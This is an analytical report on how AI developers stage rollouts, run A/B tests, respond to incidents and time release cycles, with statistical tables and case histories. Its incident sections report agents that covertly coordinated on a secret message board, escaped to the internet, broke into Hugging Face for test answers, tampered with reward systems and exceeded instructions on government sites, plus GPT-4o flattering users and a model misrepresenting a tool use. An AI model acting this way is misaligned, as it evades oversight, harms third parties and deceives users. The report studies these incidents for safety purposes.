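A staged rollout usually starts with the company's own staff, then moves to a small share of customers and then to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. After automated tests, experienced staff talked to the updated model to see whether anything felt wrong. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. OpenAI began the full rollout on 24 April 2025, finished it the next day and monitored early use for two days after that. It later planned to add an "alpha" stage to some launches, in which volunteers try a new version early.

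Staff who use a product find its faults only if they use it as customers do. In April 2026, Anthropic finished fixing the problems from three separate changes that had made its coding agent worse, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Staff missed the faults partly because they used different builds from the public, and one bug appeared only in stale sessions, as InfoQ (2026) reported. These faults were in the product around the model, but staff could miss faults in new weights in the same way. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public build. It also plans gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a set time before the company releases it more widely.

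Some companies stage a release by type of customer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 to ChatGPT's paying users on 7 October 2026 and planned to start on free users the next day, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT* (Levytam, 2026). GPT-5.6 went to a small group of partners about two weeks before its wider release. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Releasing a model to a few partners first controls who has it, but they can't generate enough use to reveal rare harms.

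Ordinary software companies have staged their updates for years. Apple's App Store offers app makers a seven-day schedule for automatic updates. Apple sends the new version to 1% of users on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and everyone on the seventh.

### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has a chance *p* of causing a certain harm. The chance that *n* conversations all pass without it is

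(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*),

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less often than *p* per conversation, a developer therefore needs about 3/*p* conversations in which it never occurs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, the developer needs 30 million conversations. The table shows how long that takes on a service with a billion conversations a day. ChatGPT may be about that size. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, who would produce a billion conversations a day if they averaged about six each per week.

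| Harm to rule out | Conversations needed | 0.1% of use | 1% of use | 10% of use | All use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |

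A larger first stage finds a rare harm days sooner, but finding it takes just as many conversations. If the harm occurs once in ten million conversations, about three people will suffer it in the first 30 million, whether those conversations take three days or 43 minutes.

A small first stage limits how many people are harmed while the developer works out what went wrong. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million conversations, users have a billion conversations a day, and the developer needs two days to recognise the harm and withdraw the model. In those two days, about 20 more people would suffer the harm if the model handled 1% of use, compared with about 2,000 at full release.

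Even a clean first stage can leave room for many cases. Three days at 1% rules out harms more frequent than one in ten million, but on a service with a billion conversations a day, a harm just below that rate would still occur almost 100 times a day after full release. In general, if a share *s* of users has the model for *t* days without any harm, the developer can be 95% confident that full release will cause fewer than

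3/(*st*)

cases a day. The size of the service cancels out. A service ten times as large rules out a rate ten times lower in the same three days, but it also has ten times as many conversations in which the harm could occur.

Developers can test a new model on more conversations in the same time by widening access as more conversations pass without a harm being found. If a service with a billion conversations a day followed Apple's schedule, the new model would handle 880 million in the first six days, compared with 60 million if access stayed at 1%.

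A developer can also use the rule of three to decide how fast to widen access. After *N* conversations without harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3/*N*, so the next *N* conversations should cause no more than about three cases. The developer could therefore allow as many conversations each day as it has already had without harm. If it started with a million conversations on the first day, it would reach a billion a day on the twelfth. But this works only if harms are detected on the day they happen. If detection takes a week, the developer knows almost nothing about the latest seven days of use and has to widen access much more slowly.

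Very frequent updates leave little time to check each version for rare harms. On a service with ten million conversations a day, a version that everyone uses for five hours has about two million conversations. If none of them leads to harm, the developer has ruled out only harms more frequent than about one in 700,000 conversations. It can combine the results from successive versions, but only by assuming that none of the updates introduced the harm.

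### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, but often they aren't. A model might harm only people with a particular illness, and harm them nearly every time. If 30 million conversations come from 6 million people, the developer has effectively made 6 million observations and can rule out only a harm that affects more than one person in two million. Among 1.2 billion users, up to 600 people could still be harmed.

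Staged rollout also relies on the first users resembling the later ones. Paying customers and volunteers probably know more about AI than the average user, and use it more for work. A fault that affects mostly teenagers might hardly appear among them. Use also changes with the season, so a model released in July may not get many questions about tax returns until the following spring.

The assumption that fails most easily is that the developer recognises every harm. If it recognises only a fraction *q*, it needs

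3/(*pq*)

conversations. Suppose users report one case in ten. The developer then needs 300 million conversations to rule out a harm of one in ten million, which at 1% of use takes 30 days instead of three. If users enjoy the fault, *q* can be close to zero, as when people in OpenAI's A/B test liked a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them.

AI classifiers can shorten this time because they can read every conversation as it happens. A classifier that recognised 90% of cases would cut the 30 days to 3.3, though people would still have to separate the real cases from the false alarms. Even a perfect classifier would need at least three days at 1% of use, because it can only find harms in conversations that have taken place.

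### How far replayed conversations can replace users

If real use is scarce, a developer can try to simulate more by replaying old conversations with the new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It worked well for fairly common problems. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

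So far, simulating deployment before release mostly can't find rare problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in its experiments at problems that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

More computing power could extend this range. Replay doesn't have to wait for people to type, so a developer with enough chips and stored conversations could replay 30 million in a day. It could also choose the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for that choice afterwards, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future improvement. If the developer could identify 1% of conversations that contained all the danger, replaying 300,000 of those would be as informative as replaying 30 million at random.

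A larger replay also doesn't correct for differences between the replay and the live service. The biggest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to a mismatch between the replay software and the live system, and say they have since fixed the suspected main cause. Without such mismatches, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but a developer can't be sure in advance that its copy of the live system has no other mismatch.

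A more basic limitation is that the users in a replay can't react to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns when estimating how often a model misbehaves. But even a perfect replay can't show whether someone follows the new model's advice, comes to rely on it or asks it for things the old model couldn't do. An AI could play the user, but Jackson and colleagues consider some error unavoidable with simulated users.

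Replay is therefore most useful before the first stage, when it can catch common faults without exposing anyone to them, but it does much less to shorten the time needed to find rare ones.

### How long an A/B test has to run

An A/B test can also be limited by volume. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* in something that happens at an average rate *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

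16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

observations. Suppose users complain about 10% of responses, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 9.7%, about the size of the improvement Cursor measured. It needs roughly 160,000 responses in each group. A group with ten million a day, or 1% of a very large service, supplies them in 23 minutes.

Changes in rare events take much longer to detect. If a harm doubles from one to two in a million, each group needs 24 million conversations, or 2.4 days at that rate. If it rises by only 10%, each group needs about 1.7 billion, which takes 168 days.

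Companies commonly run A/B tests for one or two whole weeks even when they have enough data within an hour. People use a chatbot for work on Tuesday and for other things on Sunday, so a test that covers only Tuesday may favour the wrong version. Users may also try a new model more often out of curiosity, or dislike it because its tone has changed, and either reaction can fade within days. Testing with more users would measure the first day's reaction more precisely but wouldn't show how people will react in the second week.

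Checking results repeatedly during a test makes false positives more likely. If two versions are equally good, a developer that looks at the results once has a 5% chance of seeing a significant difference. If it looks ten times as the data comes in and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. Statistical methods can correct for repeated looks, but they require stronger evidence at each one.

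The developer also needs to observe both groups at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A developer who only compared this week with last week could therefore blame a new model for an ordinary fluctuation, or miss a real fault. The three harmful changes to Claude Code were also hard to tell from normal variation, because they reached different users at different times and together looked like a vague decline, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

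A developer that updates its model every five hours would produce 67 newer versions during a two-week test, so it couldn't finish testing one version before releasing the next. It could instead keep a small group of users on an old version and compare them with everyone else. This would measure the combined effect of all the updates but wouldn't identify which one caused a problem.

### Harms that take weeks to develop

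Some harms depend on how long each person has used the model, so adding users doesn't reveal them sooner. People become dependent on a chatbot over weeks or months, so no number of first conversations would reveal this harm. A chatbot may also shift a person's political opinions gradually.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured this kind of influence by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

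Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because most of them assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

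No developer could have learned this in a day. A one-day test of open persuasion would have found an effect more than ten times as large as the one that eight weeks of hidden persuasion produced. A developer therefore can't simply take the result of a quick test as an estimate of slow influence. The two treatments differ in more than their length, though, so the ratio doesn't measure how much short tests exaggerate in general.

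More participants would have made the estimate more precise. To reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with a simple comparison, researchers need nearly 14,000 people in each group, more than four times the number in the whole experiment. They can manage with fewer if they adjust for people's earlier opinions. A large AI company could find 14,000 users in minutes, but it would still have to wait eight weeks for the result.

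Researchers also need time to find out whether an effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured people's opinions before and after they talked to GPT-4o, and again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. The first result alone couldn't have shown whether the change would persist in full or disappear, as the drop in well-being after GPT-4o's personal advice did.

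Flagship models now come out about eight weeks apart, and waiting for an eight-week study before each full release would add about that much time to the cycle. A developer could avoid the delay by studying slow effects after release, but millions of people would then have used the model for eight weeks before the results arrived. Patel's proposed 90 days of public use would at least leave time for one such study before the model could help build its successor.

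## Incident response: finding, reversing and repairing a bad update

When a fault gets past the tests and the staged rollout, the developer's response has five parts. Detection ends when someone recognises that the new version has a fault. Reversal means restoring the old version or switching off the faulty feature. Diagnosis means finding the cause, repair means removing it, and retesting means checking that the repair worked.

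A developer can reverse an update without knowing what went wrong, so users can get the earlier version back before the fault is diagnosed. The developer often needs that diagnosis before releasing the next version, which might otherwise have the same fault.

The table shows how long seven faults lasted, according to the companies' own reports.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
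| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 Apr 2025 | 29 Apr 2025 | 5 days |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sep 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude put stray foreign characters in its answers | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sep 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code forgot its earlier reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 days |
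| Claude Code kept its answers too short | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's agents used a secret message board | 12 May 2026 | 20 Jul 2026 | 69 days |

Only the GPT-4o and message board cases involved training. The others were mistakes in the software that runs Claude or in the product around it, but they show how long a company can take to find out why its model has got worse.

### GPT-4o: five days from release to reversal

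The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see a problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

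Reversing an update can be much faster if the developer keeps the old weights ready. Cursor's servers can receive and load an update in about two minutes, and could presumably go back to an earlier version as quickly.

OpenAI could have avoided the incident. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for flattery, no automated test measured it, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

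Diagnosing the fault took longer than reversing the update. On 2 May, a week after the rollout, OpenAI still had only an early assessment of the cause. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began adding a test for flattery to its release process, which should catch the same fault much sooner next time but won't detect other kinds of fault.

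### Claude: weeks to find the causes

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work over its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to that day's change.

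Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Opus 4 and 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025), while Sonnet 4 had the fault for eight days.

The remaining fault sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden it with a workaround in December 2024, then removed the workaround on 26 August because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

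Anthropic had found the root causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025). Engineers reversed faults quickly once they had identified them. They found the fault behind the stray characters on 2 September and rolled it back the same day.

Anthropic was slow to detect and diagnose the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so Anthropic's tests showed little change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also had different symptoms on different servers, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the live service. These tests can be automated, but Anthropic chose its privacy rules for good reasons and may not want to remove them.

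In the Claude Code incident of spring 2026, Anthropic lost time in other ways. Users complained soon after it lowered the default amount of thinking, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find and restored the old default only after a month. The bug that made Claude forget its reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to write shorter answers without seeing any harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

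Outsiders can sometimes notice problems that a company's tests miss. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's account, although that account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

AI may soon make diagnosis much faster. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later showed it the faulty code changes, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This was easier than the original diagnosis because engineers already knew which changes to examine and gave the model all the related code. Opus 4.7 also came out six days after Anthropic fixed the bug.

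### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 happened in July, when AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that had no users and that OpenAI never meant to release, though some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

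| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, OpenAI opens an incident and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt server |
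| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |

OpenAI had clear signs of trouble almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. Better monitoring alone wouldn't have prevented that delay, because people had seen the signs and not passed them on. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July didn't know that agents had been using the server to communicate.

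OpenAI therefore repaired the wrong thing. It blocked the known ways of taking over the server, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. But it then resumed testing a model that had been trained while agents could use such a board, and within about a day agents had found another way out. If OpenAI had first let the same agents attack a sealed copy of the new server, it might have discovered safely that they could still escape.

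OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how training had encouraged the behaviour. Agents sometimes earned rewards by accessing hidden answers or tampering with the systems around them, and such attempts became more common as training went on. Closing a security hole doesn't stop a model from looking for others, so OpenAI also had to change how it trained its models.

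OpenAI has since automated much of the detection. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

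OpenAI estimates that with this system in place, its security team would have received an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly they would catch something unfamiliar.

### Two pauses in training

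After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its statement of 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller runs.

The pause did not visibly lengthen the gap between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6, compared with the company's average gap of 68 days. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, but a company with several cycles under way can lose two weeks of training without users noticing.

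OpenAI paused training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Agents had also escaped from a supposedly secure test environment the weekend before, and the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

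This time OpenAI set no end date. Condon reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Such a pause lasts until people are convinced the safeguards are in place, and more chips can't reliably shorten it.

### Removing a fault from the weights

Engineers can't find and delete a bad behavior in a model's weights the way they can delete a bad line of code. Even a trivial case took OpenAI months to deal with. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models mentioned goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers. A single mention looked harmless, and the habit became obvious only over several generations of models, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

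The cause was a reward that favoured metaphors about creatures, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit then spread to ordinary answers, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. Early testers of GPT-5.5, which came out in April, still found that it mentioned goblins oddly often.

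More serious faults can spread in the same way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that let the reward for Claude Mythos depend on about 8% of its written reasoning. Rewarding a model based on its reasoning could teach it to hide what it is thinking. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

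A developer can repair the weights by continuing to train with a corrected reward, as Cursor did when Composer gamed its reward, or by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. A commenter on *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* thinks restarting is safest. A fault learned early affects everything the model learns afterwards, and training only against the misbehaviour a monitor catches may teach the model to evade the monitor.

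Restarting training can take far longer than reversing an update. If a fault enters on the third day of a three-week run and the developer discovers it at the end, they must repeat 18 days of training from the last clean checkpoint. Automated monitoring can reduce the repeated training by detecting the fault earlier.

### How failures lengthen the release interval

Suppose a developer plans a release every *T* days, each release has a chance *p* of failing, and a failure delays the next release by *R* days. The average interval is then

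*T* + *pR*.

If updates are planned every 7 days and each has a 10% chance of failing and needing a 14-day recovery, the average gap between updates is 8.4 days. Users would usually get a new version every week, but about one gap in ten would last three weeks.

Recovery time matters much more when the planned interval is short. The table keeps the 14-day recovery and compares two cases, one where every release has a 10% chance of failing and one where a smaller update is proportionally less likely to fail.

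| Planned interval | Average if 10% of releases fail | Average if smaller updates fail less often |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8.4 days | 8.4 days |
| 1 day | 2.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 5 hours | 39 hours | 6 hours |

If 10% of five-hour updates failed and each recovery took 14 days, the developer would spend most of its time recovering. Cutting recovery to 2 days would reduce the average time per update from 39 hours to just under 10. On the weekly schedule, the same improvement would also save 1.2 days per update, but that is a much smaller share of the cycle. Developers that want very short cycles therefore have the most to gain from automating incident response.

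The formula assumes that work on the next release stops after a failure. A developer that can restore the old version and continue with other improvements loses less time, as long as those improvements don't depend on the faulty version.

### How many versions inherit a fault

If a fault takes *D* days to detect and the developer releases a version every *T* days, about

*D*/*T*

later versions may build on it. With a detection time of ten days and a five-hour cycle, that is 48 versions. With releases 60 days apart, the developer would probably find the fault before the next one came out, although versions already in training might contain it.

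Keeping 48 old versions takes little storage when the differences between them compress to a few gigabytes, as Cursor's do. A developer with a reliable test for a fault can quickly find the version that introduced it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first faulty version, and so on. Six tests are enough for 48 versions. This works only if such a test exists and the fault appeared all at once. It would not work if, for example, each update had made the model slightly more flattering.

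Returning to the last good version would also undo ten days of learning. The developer couldn't fully recover that learning from stored data, because the data is off-policy, meaning the restored version didn't generate it. The developer might prefer to keep the latest version and train the fault away, at the risk of leaving traces of the fault.

### Whether faster cycles are safer

OpenAI has drawn opposite lessons about speed from two incidents. After the GPT-4o incident, it concluded that tests would never catch everything and that it would keep moving quickly to fix problems, but it slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack to keep its safeguards ahead of its models.

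A fast retraining cycle helps most with faults that the old version has too. If someone discovers a new way to make every existing version help with a crime, restoring an earlier one is useless, and the developer has to train a better one. If the fault took ten days to detect, users would wait about 70 days for the fix with a 60-day cycle, but just over ten days with a five-hour cycle. A fast cycle helps much less when the latest update introduced the fault, because a developer with a slow cycle can restore the old version just as quickly.

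Small updates also contain fewer changes, which should make diagnosis easier. OpenAI might have found the cause of GPT-4o's flattery sooner if it had released the changes one at a time. But the flattery seems to have come from the changes in combination, so the early updates would have looked fine. If updates arrive faster than the developer can detect faults, several faults can overlap and make the evidence harder to interpret, as happened at Anthropic.

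The argument that fast cycles are riskier depends on how often small updates fail. At any moment, the average number of undetected faults in use is

*pD*/*T*,

if each failed release adds one fault and the developer removes it as soon as it finds it. With a 10% failure rate and ten-day detection, a developer with 60-day releases has an undetected fault less than 2% of the time. One with five-hour updates has almost five such faults at once. But if the failure rate falls in proportion to the size of the update, the two developers are equally exposed.

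When a single failure can do lasting damage, a quick repair is a poor substitute for catching the fault before release. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model and most users would be no worse off, but stopping its agents on 20 July didn't undo the break-in a week earlier.

Public information doesn't show how often small updates fail. Cursor has described two faults in Composer's reward, but not how many versions went out before it noticed them. If failures take equally long to detect, a developer that updates every five hours could have only one failure in 2,880 updates to be no more exposed than a developer whose 60-day releases fail 10% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate would take about 8,600 updates without a failure, or almost five years. A higher failure rate would show up much sooner, so a few months of honest records could disprove the claim that fast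 cycles are equally safe but couldn't prove it.

Developers could learn more quickly by planting harmless faults. One team could secretly train a small quirk, such as a fondness for goblins, into a test version used by staff. It could then measure how long another team takes to notice the quirk and how many later versions still have it after the repair. Repeating this with large, infrequent updates and small, frequent ones would show whether small faults are easier to remove or just harder to notice.

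## Adding up the stages for three kinds of update

A production update, a post-training update and a full retrain share most of their stages, but a different stage takes longest in each. The table gives estimated times for each stage at a large AI company, both today and if everything machines could do were automated. Entries marked (m) have been measured or reported. The others are assumptions, or calculations that depend on at least one assumption.

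| Stage | Production update: today | Shortest | Post-training update: today | Shortest | Full retrain: today | Shortest | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 3.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 days | 1.1 days | 7 days | 1.1 days | Human: how soon users react |
| Pretraining | – | – | – | – | 90 days (m) | 26 days | Physical |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 10 days | 3.5 days | 21 days | 7 days | Physical |
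| Evaluation | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 3 days | 1 day (m) | 3 days | 1 day (m) | Physical: the slowest attempt |
| Red-teaming | – | – | 8 days (m) | 1 day | 8 days (m) | 1 day | Physical, or human if people have to do it |
| Staged rollout | 2 minutes (m) | 2 minutes (m) | 7 days | 3 days | 7 days | 3 days | Statistical |
| Incident response, on average | 1 hour | 0.1 hours | 1.4 days | 0.2 days | 1.4 days | 0.2 days | Physical: training the repair |
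| **Total in series** | 6 hours | 2 hours | 36 days | 10 days | 137 days | 39 days | |

Cursor has reported that a production update takes five hours in total, but the split between stages is a guess. The sixth hour is the average delay from failed updates. The entries for incident response are based on the assumptions that 10% of larger releases fail, that five-hour updates fail far less often because each changes so little, and that automation cuts recovery from 14 days to 2. One case at Anthropic suggests that at least diagnosis can get that much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two to three days.

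The reinforcement learning entries assume 1,000 steps for a post-training update and 2,000 for a new base model. Each step takes 15 minutes today and 5 minutes at best, which is the range Cursor's supplier gave. The eight days for red-teaming is the median length of the nine outside evaluations whose length is public. The minimum for staged rollout is the time needed to rule out a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, if the update handles 1% of a billion conversations a day.

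In the fully automated post-training update, the training run and the rollout take up two thirds of the ten days. Of these two, a more capable AI could shorten only the training run, by writing better software for it. In the full retrain, 64 of the 98 days saved come from pretraining. A company would save those 64 days by needing less computation or using more chips, so automating people's jobs would contribute little to that saving.

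By these figures, a full retrain today takes 122 days from the start of pretraining to release. Public dates suggest this total is plausible, even if the division between stages is wrong. At least 126 days passed between GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff and its release, although Astra may not have been a full retrain, and Google spent at most five months on Gemini 4. The estimate of 36 days for a post-training update is well short of the 60 to 68 days between flagship releases, possibly because developers train for longer than assumed here or wait until an improvement is large enough to be worth a launch.

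No law currently sets any of these minimums. If the US government used all 30 days of access under its voluntary framework, and the developer ran its own tests at the same time, the shortest post-training update would take 38 days instead of ten.

### Stages that can overlap

Red-teamers can test an earlier checkpoint while training continues, as they did with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Red-teaming then adds no time to the update if it finishes before training does. Automated evaluation still adds time, because the developer has to run it on the final version.

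A developer can also gather data for the next version while rolling out the current one. This shortens the time between releases but not the cycle for each version. In a full retrain, the developer can collect user data during pretraining, since only post-training uses that data.

| Update | In series | Testing during training | Also gathering data early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, today | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
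| Production, shortest | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Post-training, today | 36 days | 28 days | 21 days |
| Post-training, shortest | 10 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| Full retrain, today | 137 days | 129 days | 122 days |
| Full retrain, shortest | 39 days | 38 days | 37 days |

Overlapping stages doesn't shorten a production update, because the update needs on-policy data. For a post-training update, overlap saves 15 of the 36 days needed today, but it would save only two of the ten needed with full automation. Testing and data collection would then be so short that running them alongside other work would save little time.

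### The two least certain entries

AI companies rarely publish how long their reinforcement learning runs take. The 3.5-day minimum assumes short attempts. If each attempt takes eight hours and the training data can come from model versions up to eight updates old, 500 steps take at least 18.5 days. A run for a new base model, with twice as many steps, would take at least 37 days.

The single day of red-teaming is just as doubtful, because it assumes that human testers would find nothing that automated testing had missed. In early 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, and both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. The exercises tested monitoring systems, not new models, but a developer that dropped its human testers might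 miss similar vulnerabilities.

The next table shows the shortest cycle under different assumptions, with red-teaming and reinforcement learning starting at the same time.

| Assumption | Post-training update | Full retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempts, one day of automated red-teaming | 9 days | 38 days |
| Eight-hour attempts | 24 days | 68 days |
| Three weeks of testing by people | 26 days | 52 days |
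| Both | 26 days | 68 days |

Either change alone nearly triples the minimum time for a post-training update, but making both raises it no further than human testing alone does. A developer that trains its model on long tasks can therefore keep its human testers with almost no added delay, provided they can learn enough from an unfinished model.

The production update's minimum time depends most on how soon users react. If they take a day instead of an hour, it rises from two hours to about 25.

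### Eight times as much code

None of these minimums has been reached, because people still do much of the work. But according to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, and Claude had written over 80% of it. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

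In March, 130 of the company's research staff estimated how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was about four times. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as meaning that AI is as useful as letting everyone do four hours of work, meetings included, in every hour. It considers that very unlikely.

### How METR measured the speed of progress

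METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress followed in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

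Most of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from Anthropic's capability index. METR found that scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's comparison included unreleased models, and that one of its most useful dates was the day a model became available to most employees.

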